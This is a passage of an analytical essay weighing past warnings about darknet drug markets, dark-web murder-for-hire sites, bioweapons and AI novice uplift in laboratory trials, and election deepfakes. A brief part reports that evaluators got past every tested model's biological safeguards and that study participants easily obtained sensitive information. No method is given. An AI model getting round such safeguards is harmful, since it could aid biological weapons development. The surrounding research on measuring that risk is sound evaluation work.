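| September 2013 | Silk Road | about $90m | ratings |
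| 2013–2015 | 16 markets | $150m–180m | ratings |
| 2021 | all darknet markets | $2.7bn | blockchain |
| 2022 | all darknet markets | $1.3bn | blockchain |
| 2025 | all darknet markets | $2.5bn | blockchain |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from a UN report quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Estimated Size of Drug Markets on the Dark Web*, and the latest from UNODC's *Darknet sales*. Estimates depend heavily on the method. UNODC (2021) valued the major dark web drug markets at only $315m a year. The higher figures are probably due mostly to Hydra, a Russian-language market that received about 80% of all darknet market payments in 2021, according to the US Justice Department.

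Hydra opened in 2015 and grew to 17 million customer accounts and 19,000 sellers, but it attracted little attention in the West. It did not depend on the post because couriers hid packages in parks, stairwells and woods, and buyers received the location after paying. Sellers also offered stolen data, forged documents and money laundering.

Even at its height in 2021, the darknet trade was worth about 1.5% of retail drug sales in North America and Europe. Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026), in *€31bn drug trade, 7,600 deaths*, value the EU's drug market alone at €31bn a year. If every darknet sale in 2025 had gone to an EU customer, those sales would still have made up only about 7% of that market, and the biggest darknet markets served Russian speakers. A UN report covered by Dawn (2022) concluded that the internet had not dramatically changed drug supply chains. The warning about Silk Road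 was a false alarm as a forecast of the drug trade's size, which is a separate question from whether the police could stop these markets.

### What police operations achieved

The police caught Ulbricht without defeating Tor. A tax investigator searching the web found early posts advertising Silk Road, and a later post from the same account gave an email address in Ulbricht's name. The FBI arrested him in October 2013 and seized the site. He received a life sentence in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

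Within weeks of the seizure, buyers and sellers moved to two rivals, Black Market Reloaded and Sheep Marketplace. Both closed before the end of the year, and Sheep's operators apparently took the customers' deposits. According to Soska and Christin, total sales were well above their pre-seizure level by late January 2014, less than four months after the seizure. Cannabis rose to as much as half of all sales after each shock, then took two or three months to return to its normal share. Sellers may have preferred drugs with lighter penalties when they felt exposed.

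In November 2014 police forces in the US and Europe closed Silk Road 2.0 and several smaller markets in Operation Onymous. Customers moved to Agora and Evolution, and within weeks total sales had recovered to more than half their earlier level. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, found that many dealers retired after the operation but that prices did not rise, which suggests that supply never ran short. Europol conceded that the remaining markets had recovered, and added that users on message boards expressed more fear of exit scams than of the police.

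Technically minded supporters expected drug trade to move next to a market that nobody could seize. According to Arps and Christin (2020), developers conceived OpenBazaar in 2014 as a response to the Silk Road seizure, with no central server or operator. But the developers soon turned to ordinary online trade, and drug sellers kept using centralised markets that the police could close. This was another case where a capability existed but was not adopted, probably because customers cared more about escrow and a large choice of sellers than about seizure.

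Two later operations did more damage. In the summer of 2017 the FBI closed AlphaBay, then the largest market, while Dutch police were secretly running its competitor Hansa, to which many AlphaBay users fled. The Dutch collected names and addresses for about a month before announcing the operation. Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh found that sellers who moved on from Hansa were more likely to change their names and encryption keys, and so lose the reputations they had built. Closing one market among many had done little, but Hydra handled most of the trade when German police seized its servers in April 2022. Worldwide darknet sales halved that year and had still not quite regained their 2021 level by 2025.

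None of these studies shows whether fewer people took drugs as a result, because they measure sales on the dark web and don't count buyers who go back to a local dealer.

### Murder for sale

Christin notes that Silk Road's rules banned assassinations and stolen data, and a sister site that sold guns closed for lack of business. Other sites offered killings. A New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald describes the early assumption that the dark web was full of assassins awaiting orders, but it reports no known murder by any site set up to offer killings.

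The best evidence comes from Chris Monteiro, a London systems administrator who hacked into one of the sites, Besa Mafia. He found records of 283 people who had paid, and emails in which the operator asked for help making convincing videos without anyone dying. Monteiro had written an article calling such sites scams, and on the podcast Darknet Diaries he says someone with a Romanian internet address edited it to state that the sites were real. The fraud worked only on people who believed the warnings about these sites, so the operators had good reason to spread those warnings.

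Roddy and Holt (2020), in *An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online*, were more cautious. They studied 24 sites and suggested that sellers' efforts to look trustworthy cast doubt on press reports that every advertisement was false. But a fraudster would make the same efforts, and the study looked only at the sites' text and pictures. Its other findings suggest fraud. Eighteen of the 24 sites required payment in advance, and only three mentioned any kind of refund. A cheap killing cost $23,300 on average, more than researchers had found people paying offline, and Roddy and Holt note that overpricing in stolen-data markets can be a sign of fraud.

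Ulbricht seems to have been a victim of the same trick. Prosecutors said he paid about $730,000 in bitcoin to have six people killed. An undercover agent staged one of the deaths, and a swindler probably invented the others.

The sites were still dangerous because their customers really wanted people killed. Cybersecurity Ventures' *How a British Journalist Exposed a Hitman for Hire Website* reports that one operation, which included Besa Mafia, took more than £400,000 from people who ordered the deaths of about 175 others. A man in Minnesota paid about $6,000 and, when no killer came, murdered his wife himself. By 2020, information Monteiro had handed over had led to nine arrests. The information identified people who wanted someone dead, but police forces were slow to use it because of how he had obtained it.

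The warning about public assassination shops was a false alarm, but two cases complicate that verdict. Around 2018 a drug trafficker apparently hired two teenagers through an ordinary dark web drug market to kill a Russian police investigator. More recently, Swedish gangs have recruited teenagers for shootings through encrypted messaging apps, and in April 2025 Europol set up a task force on what it calls violence as a service. Nobody who gave the warning foresaw that gangs would use the internet to find children willing to kill.

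Emily Wilson, a security researcher quoted in the Times article, complained that hitman stories drew attention away from drug markets and stolen personal data. Genesis Market, which police closed in April 2023, had offered logins from more than 1.5 million infected computers. Ransomware affiliates buy such access, and researchers also search the forums around this trade for offenders' discussions of AI tools.

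### Whether the markets reduced violence

Aldridge and Décary-Hétu argued that online markets should make drug dealing less violent, since people who never meet cannot easily rob or shoot one another and online sellers have no physical territory to defend. VICE News and others took up this idea, which was the opposite of the usual warning. Survey evidence supports it for buyers. Monica Barratt and colleagues found that people who had bought drugs on these markets reported far fewer threats and much less violence there than when they bought from friends or from dealers in person.

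But most of the killing in the drug trade happens higher up, among traffickers and producers, and dark web markets don't change how cocaine leaves Colombia. Even on the street, they may reduce violence less than they seem to. Vital City's *A Narcotics Everything Store* points out that cheap mobile phones had already let many dealers leave open street markets in the early 2000s. Hydra's system shifted some of the violence to couriers. Sellers paid men to beat couriers who stole the packages they were supposed to hide. Ulbricht, who ran the original market and talked of peaceful trade, tried to settle his own disputes by murder. I accept the claim that these markets reduce violence in small sales by post in rich countries, but I doubt it for the rest of the trade.

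Drug markets also cause harms other than violence. Drug Policy Facts quotes a study by James Martin and colleagues of dark web sales after the US tightened its rules on a common prescription painkiller in 2014. Opioid sales on American dark web markets rose and stayed higher, but there was no such change for other drugs or in other countries. Within two years, fentanyl, which can kill in tiny amounts, went from the least bought prescription opioid on these markets to the second most bought.

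### From Tor to ordinary apps

Darknet markets are still short-lived. UNODC's *Darknet markets* puts their average life between 2010 and 2023 at one year and four months. Abacus, then the largest market for Western customers, had grown as its rivals disappeared. Police closed another rival, Archetyp, in June 2025, and in July Abacus's operators vanished, apparently with users' deposits. TorZon is now thought to be the largest market for Western customers, but Kraken and three other markets for Russian speakers, which grew after Hydra closed, are bigger. UNODC also sees signs that sales of more than $1,000 now bring in more revenue than smaller ones, which would mean that Aldridge and Décary-Hétu's description fits today's markets better than it fit Silk Road.

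According to UNODC, people now buy far more drugs at retail through social media than on the dark web. A UN report quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drugs and Social Media* found that by late 2017 dealers in Denmark, Iceland and Sweden already used Facebook and Instagram more than any other platforms, while Finns still mostly used darknet markets. Many dealers now advertise and take orders on the messaging app Telegram. Buyers there usually have no escrow and much weaker anonymity than Tor provides, but evidently most do not mind. The warning that the internet would change drug dealing was therefore misdirected, because lawmakers concentrated on software that hides people's identities while the larger retail trade grew on apps that most customers already had on their phones.

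Telegram has also hosted criminal markets far larger than Silk Road. Merchants on Huione Guarantee, a Chinese-language network of channels, sold money laundering and stolen data, largely to gangs running online scams, and the operators provided escrow much as Ulbricht had. The blockchain analysis company Elliptic traced about $27bn in payments to the network, over 100 times Silk Road's lifetime sales. Telegram removed the channels in May 2025, but within weeks the merchants had moved to Tudou Guarantee, a rival on the same app.

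## Bioweapons warnings and the role of hands-on skill

Terrorists and lone attackers have used biological weapons so rarely that researchers have very few cases to count, unlike sales on Silk Road or ransoms paid by companies. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) have instead studied the people who tried to build such weapons and asked what went wrong. They concluded that much of the necessary skill is not passed on through documents. That became the usual reply to warnings about AI and biology, and in 2025 researchers tested it in a large laboratory trial.

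### From Tokyo to the bird flu papers

In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Investigators then learned that the cult had also tried to make biological weapons. In 1997 William Cohen, the US defense secretary, held up a bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of anthrax could kill half the people in a city the size of Washington.

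Later warnings concerned published research. In 2002 scientists in New York State built a virus from its published genetic sequence, and critics feared that terrorists would do the same. In late 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out details from two papers on bird flu, then relented a few months later. In 2015 Daniel Gerstein, a former homeland security official, still thought the world was "one rogue microbiologist away" from a potentially devastating attack. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) quote this line in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, in a review of a book on the subject.

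Few of these warnings had a date. One exception was *World at Risk* (2008), the report of a commission that Congress set up under the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. It predicted that, unless governments acted urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that they were more likely to obtain a biological weapon than a nuclear one. No terrorist attack of that kind caused mass deaths in those years. Precautions probably don't explain this, because in January 2010 the commission gave the US government an F for its readiness to respond to a biological attack. However, that grade covered limiting the damage more than preventing an attack.

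In the best-known attack of the period, somebody posted anthrax to American news organisations and senators in autumn 2001, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory. He killed himself before any trial, and a scientific panel later judged that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the warnings were misdirected, because the attacker was an insider with decades of training who did not need to learn from journal articles.

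### What held the weapons programmes back

Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to pass on in writing, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons depend on it so heavily that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the bomb would in an important sense be uninvented. Their best evidence is the difficulty of copying a bomb. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The Soviets spent some of that time producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so the delay overstates the effect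 of missing skill.

Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes the early failures of Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952. Its designers had all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, partly because they wanted to try new materials and techniques.

Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, argued that tacit knowledge matters in biology in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). According to Patel's write-up of a talk she gave that year, she argued that analysts concentrate on written knowledge and forget tacit knowledge. Her cases, listed in Georgia Tech's announcement of the talk, include the mobile weapons laboratories that the US accused Iraq of having. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had any.

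In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) and a 2014 book with the same main title, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied past weapons programmes and found that information and expertise alone did not guarantee success. Her book compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. Eden and colleagues summarise her findings. Secrecy and rigid planning led Soviet staff to follow "correct" procedures and sometimes to fake results. Constant reorganisation weakened the American programme. Both countries had long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites, and Aum lost skills when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. One of the bird flu papers was eight pages long, but a large team had spent ten years preparing the experiment and four carrying it out.

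In her account, success depends on hands-on skill and on whether colleagues trust one another, stay together and have competent managers. A New Scientist reviewer, quoted in Pandora Report's *GMU Biodefense Published*, concluded from the book that failure was the main feature of these programmes. That is too strong for the Soviet programme, which produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. Dennis's conclusion about nuclear weapons fits better. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but probably doesn't stop it.

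A small group may not survive the delay, but the evidence for that comes largely from Aum. The cult's failure is informative because it had money and trained scientists, but it was only one group, and its management was peculiar. Techniques also come to require less tacit knowledge over time. Dennis gives the example of a now standard method for copying DNA, which at first worked in each laboratory only for one technician with "golden hands" but is now done by a machine that laboratories can buy.

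### Novices in the laboratory

Early studies of AI supported the sceptics. RAND (2024) compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without language models and found no substantial increase in risk, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described research on AI biorisk as young and often speculative. Models then improved quickly. According to the AI evaluation group METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But these were written questions, and the STS argument concerns hands-on laboratory work.

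Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest test of that. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, with goals but no instructions. The tasks imitated stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Vogel sat on the study's advisory board.

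The success rates come from Hong and colleagues and from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
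| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Biologists and people with strong forecasting records had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish the core tasks. They overestimated both groups and wrongly expected AI to more than double the rate. However, the last row compares only four people who finished with AI and five who finished without it, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. A modest benefit is therefore likely, but a very large one for the average novice in mid-2025 is unlikely.

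The trial is less reassuring about the skill barrier itself. Five people with no AI and almost no experience completed all three core tasks in at most 156 hours. That is more than the 2% or 3% of participants who would have finished if success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, so a few able people probably did well at everything. Such people matter more to the risk than the average participant. However, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. The trial also did not test management and secrecy, which had caused much of the trouble in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases.

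The study also found that growing cells, which the researchers had thought would depend most on tacit skill, was much easier than they expected, and assembling DNA was harder. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching a video of someone's hands seems to replace some of the contact between people that STS scholars have stressed, as criminologists have for newcomers to cybercrime.

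*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had also often given wrong advice, for instance about which materials to choose. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Part of what stopped novices was therefore bad information, which developers can correct without teaching anyone hands-on skills. Citing the 2025 result as evidence about current models assumes that this improvement makes little difference.

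In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with no lab work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

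The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with a group using the internet. These are odds, not probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have. AISI also reported that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but it published no figures for these findings. Hong and colleagues found no such link between usage and success in growing cells.

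*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against comparing effects across such different kinds of study. Most of the studies involve novices, but the review suggests that even a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms for a state with specialists and advanced equipment.

### Is the barrier overstated?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND reject the STS reply, arguing that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They argue that what people call tacit knowledge breaks down into smaller abilities, many of which a model can describe in words. They questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus.

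Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. Breivik had no scientific training and learned the chemistry mostly online. In *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia explains that they chose the case because Breivik's notes show him choosing between alternatives and solving problems as they arose, which the sceptics say an untrained person can't do alone. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory.

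The example shows that a determined amateur can acquire difficult practical skills without a teacher. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because Brent and McKelvey picked a man who succeeded. Explosives also behave more predictably than living organisms, whose tendency to change is central to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Brent and McKelvey's test of the models covered only written answers, and that kind of capability did not produce a large effect in the 2025 trial.

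Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio, make a narrower argument that is harder to answer. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, the failures of large weapons programmes are weak evidence about that route, because those programmes attempted something more ambitious.

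AI companies have acted as though the skill barrier might fail. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, and in July OpenAI began treating a model as highly capable in biology. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to its decision, though earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model would let a novice cause a disaster, but Anthropic said it could no longer rule that out. These classifications are precautions, so the absence of an attack doesn't show that they were unwarranted.

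AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although the time experts needed to do this for biological requests rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. Developers can't enforce safeguards on models that anyone can download and alter.

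Companies also differ on what to compare a model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's new model or an existing rival, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant and involved no laboratory work. A rival model is a reasonable baseline for the marginal risk of one release, but if each developer compares its model with the last one released, increases in risk that each look small can add up to a large one.

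### What thirty quiet years can show

In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), a review on his website, the physician Amesh Adalja recalls that audiences almost always asked him why no large bioweapons attack had occurred if the weapons were so easy to make. He had never found his own answers satisfactory, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book changed how he thought about the question.

But the absence of attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is *p* each year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over 30 years, the rough period since the Tokyo attack, that gives:

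| Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of 30 years without one | Average deaths per year if an attack kills a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4% | 100,000 |
| 1% | 74% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 1,000 |

Decades without a major attack are good evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, but they hardly distinguish 1% from 0.1%, although the expected deaths differ tenfold. For the Michelangelo computer virus, a single day was enough to show that the forecast was hundreds of times too high. Estimating the risk of an attack from past decades also assumes that the risk stays constant, which people who warn about AI deny.

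Warnings of an attack are also hard to disprove, because the people who make them can say after any number of quiet years that the attack is still coming. Even a forecast with a deadline may be impossible to score. The astronomer Martin Rees predicted that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties in an event beginning by the end of 2020, and the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him. Covid-19 caused far more than that, but scientists still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory accident.

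The danger of a technology that supplies skill depends on why attacks have been so rare. It could be very dangerous if would-be attackers have lacked skill, as Aum did. It matters less if skilled people have almost never wanted to attack, as the large number of harmless microbiologists suggests, though it would still give the rare person with the motive a better chance.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would become twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five. If the risk from people whom such help would affect rises in proportion to novices' success, this implies that the forecasters attribute about a quarter of the present risk to those people. The forecasters agreed more closely after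 learning the 2025 result and one another's forecasts, but closer agreement about such a rare event is not evidence that their forecasts are well calibrated.

The possible harm is large enough to justify precautions at probabilities too low to act on for most crimes, as long as the precautions don't add to the danger. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that misunderstanding what makes weapons hard to build can create new ways to acquire them. After the anthrax letters, the US paid for many new high-security laboratories to study dangerous microbes, and so gave more people the hands-on experience that the FBI believed the sender had.

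## Deepfakes in elections, fraud and sexual abuse

Within a few years, forecasters had thousands of deepfake cases to count, unlike with bioweapons. A deepfake is a picture, video or recording that AI has generated or altered so that a person seems to do or say something they never did. The name comes from a Reddit user who, in late 2017, posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces added. Over the following years, officials and researchers warned that deepfakes would swing elections, help swindlers impersonate people and help abusers target women. Much the same software serves all three purposes, so its capabilities can't explain most of the difference in outcomes.

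### The 2019 ranking

In February 2019, University College London (UCL) invited 31 people to a two-day workshop on how criminals might use AI over the next 15 years. Fourteen were academics, ten worked for the police, the military or other public bodies, and seven came from companies. Most worked in Britain. They split into six groups and rated each imagined crime on four scales: the harm it would do, the criminal's profit (which could include achieving aims such as spreading terror), how achievable it was, and how hard it would be to stop.

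For each scale, a group wrote the crimes on sticky notes and arranged them on a grid with four places in the middle column and only one at either end, which prevented anyone from calling everything extremely serious. The organisers averaged the groups' results, rescaled them so that zero was average, and calculated

severity = min(*A* + *D*, *H* + *P*)

where *A* is achievability, *D* the difficulty of stopping the crime, *H* harm and *P* profit. Only the smaller sum counts, so a crime ranks high only if delegates think it both likely to succeed and damaging. A crime that scores +1 for *A*, +1 for *D*, −1.5 for *H* and 0 for *P* ends up at −1.5, however easy it is to commit.

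UCL's *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) reported that fake audio and video came first in a ranking of AI-enabled crimes. Science 2.0's *'Deepfakes' Are The Most Worrisome Form Of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave the number of crimes as 20, but the published ranking has 18. About half of the 15-year period covered by the ranking has now passed.

| Crime | Rating in 2019 | Position in late 2026 |
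| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake audio and video | high (first) | common in sexual abuse, established in fraud, little measured effect on elections |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | high | no known terrorist attack |
| Tailored phishing | high | common, but its effect on losses is unclear |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | high | mostly demonstrations by researchers |
| Large-scale blackmail | high | sexual extortion is widespread, often without AI |
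| AI-written fake news | high | plentiful, little measured effect on votes |
| Cyberattacks that use machine learning | medium | attackers now use AI agents |
| Burglar robots | low | no known cases |

The delegates gave no rates or dates, so nobody can score their ranking strictly. They were right to put fake audio and video near the top, but none of their examples was sexual. They described a swindler posing as someone's child on a video call, a caller talking their way into a secure system, and a fake video of a politician. The organisers acknowledged that current events, including anxiety about election interference, had shaped the ratings. During the workshop, news broke that OpenAI was withholding a text generator, GPT-2, partly for fear that people would use it to write fake news.

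Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) overstated the ranking, citing it as placing deepfakes among "the biggest threats faced by society today". The delegates had compared deepfakes only with other crimes that AI might assist.

### Ninety percent by 2026

The same Europol report is the usual source for the claim that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Europol attributed the estimate to "experts", and its footnote cites a single book, *Deepfakes* (2020), by the writer and consultant Nina Schick.

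Schick's own statements were narrower. When Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, asked about positive uses of the technology, she said some experts expected up to 90% of audiovisual content online to be synthetic by the end of the decade, and called this "a really punchy stat". In *We need to talk about data*, she gave the figure as 90% of online video within five to seven years and granted that it might be ambitious. She did not name the experts either time. Riparbelli was making similar forecasts then as head of Synthesia, a company that sells AI video and that Schick praised in the interview. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* (2025), he recalls predicting five years earlier that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025, though this doesn't prove he was her source.

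Europol broadened a claim about video to cover all online content, but it kept the qualifiers "as much as" and "may". The press then dropped them. The headline of Harrison's article in *Experts* stated that 90% of online content "Will Be AI-Generated by 2026".

The marketing firm Graphite examined 65,000 articles and found that AI wrote more than half of the new ones in English. *EU predicts AI supremacy online in 2026* (2025) cited this finding when it called the forecast "remarkably prescient", but half is well short of 90%, and Schick had been talking about video, not written articles. The share also stopped climbing. UTS (2026) lists a Graphite study in its references that, judging by its title, found only that AI writes as many online articles as humans do. Nobody has measured AI's share of all online content, which could mean what people post, what exists or what people watch. Even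 an accurate figure would be of little use for assessing crime, since Europol itself noted that most synthetic media serves purposes such as gaming.

### Elections

In 2018 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that a well-timed fake could tip an election, and the US senator Marco Rubio compared the power of deepfakes to that of nuclear weapons. Similar warnings came before the 2020 presidential election, but no deepfake of any consequence appeared. Schick, who thought disinformation was roughly as serious as climate change, blamed "hysterical" reporting for some of the fear. She told Wiblin that nobody needed deepfakes yet because older kinds of political falsehood already worked well.

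Almost two billion people could vote in 2024, and that January the World Economic Forum named misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. That month, voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6m fine and felony charges, but a jury later acquitted the consultant of the charges. Nobody repeated the scheme on that scale during the campaign.

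In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested the warnings about deepfakes in elections. They examined all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections in 2024. In 39 cases they found no intent to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his own voice to speak to voters. For the other 39, they estimated that a similar fake made without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

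People make "cheap fakes" with ordinary editing or by passing off old footage as new. In the American campaign, fact-checkers recorded these seven times as often as AI-generated content, and in Bangladesh over 20 times as often as deepfakes. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a real speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, which made him appear to predict his opponent's victory.

The study relies on WIRED's list, which contains what journalists noticed and so leaves out most of what circulates in private chat groups. The list also includes four financial scams and at least one video that a hired actor performed without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected their essay, which at first said that most of the uses were not deceptive. The share was exactly half, or 39 of 74 if the scams are left out. Although a single fake costs little to make without AI, AI could still help someone who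 wants to make thousands of different ones.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, reached a similar conclusion from their own counts. By May 2024 they had found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, TechInformed reported. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that they then found 16 viral cases during the British election that July and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. The American campaign had far more, but Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) quotes the institute as calling the volume "still relatively moderate".

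Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told Parliament that there was no conclusive evidence that AI falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. Few people had used AI to mislead, compared with politicians and influencers who simply made false statements, and most of the audience for deepfakes already agreed with them. Fear of AI also did some harm. Strangers abused a real British candidate online after his edited-looking profile picture led to rumours that he was an AI invention.

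"No conclusive evidence" is weaker than it sounds, because no one ran a study that could have detected a shift of half a percentage point. The counts do rule out the large and obvious disruption that most of the warnings described. Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, reports the institute's call for social media platforms to give researchers specific data on harmful campaigns. Times Higher Education's *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation* complained that "Nothing to see here" had become as unhelpful as the doom-mongering, at a time when Australian journalists were exposing a foreign disinformation campaign aimed at British voters.

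Some sceptics had predicted this result. In October 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier disputed three common arguments, that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it more closely to each reader. They argued that misinformation was already abundant and that a small group of people consume most of it, so additional misinformation would mainly compete for the same readers. They added that anyone with editing software could already make good fakes, and that tailored political messages had shown only limited effects. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* reports Simon's view that moral panics shouldn't drive AI regulation. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) wrote that older sources of influence had overshadowed AI in 2024.

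Their argument is strongest on quantity and weaker on persuasion, where it relies on studies of advertising rather than conversation. In experiments that David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposing voters was about ten points. The researchers recruited people to talk to the chatbot, which a campaign would struggle to do, but the results show that the limit on persuasion may be voters' attention rather than the power of the message.

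*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for the shortage of deceptive deepfakes. It found that influencers and political consultants usually make their use of AI obvious, because a secret fake could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. If that is right, warnings about deepfakes helped to prevent them by contributing to the laws and public suspicion that creators fear. Fear of these consequences can't be the whole explanation, though, because deceptive cheap fakes were plentiful in 2024 and their makers ran some of the same risks.

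#### Whether deepfakes destroy trust in recordings

Some philosophers worried more about deepfakes undermining recordings as evidence than about their effect on any one election. Regina Rini argued in 2020 that recordings act as a backstop for what people say, because speakers are more honest when a tape might contradict them, and that this backstop fails if anyone can fake a tape. Joshua Habgood-Coote replied in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023) that people trust recordings because there are social norms about who may record, edit and publish, and consequences for breaking them, and have never trusted recordings simply because machines made them. Photographers were altering pictures in the nineteenth century, and Kapoor and Narayanan mention a 1912 bill in the US Congress that would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent. Habgood-Coote accepts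 that deepfakes are a problem, but thinks that relying mainly on detection software treats a social problem as a technical one.

Some evidence bears on how well the norms hold under strain. Politicians can exploit doubt about what is real by dismissing real footage as fake, which Chesney and Citron called the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely claimed "misinformation" regained some support when people had read about a scandal, but largely failed to when people had seen it on video. This supports Habgood-Coote, but the researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was common, so the result can't settle whether the norms still hold.

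#### After 2024

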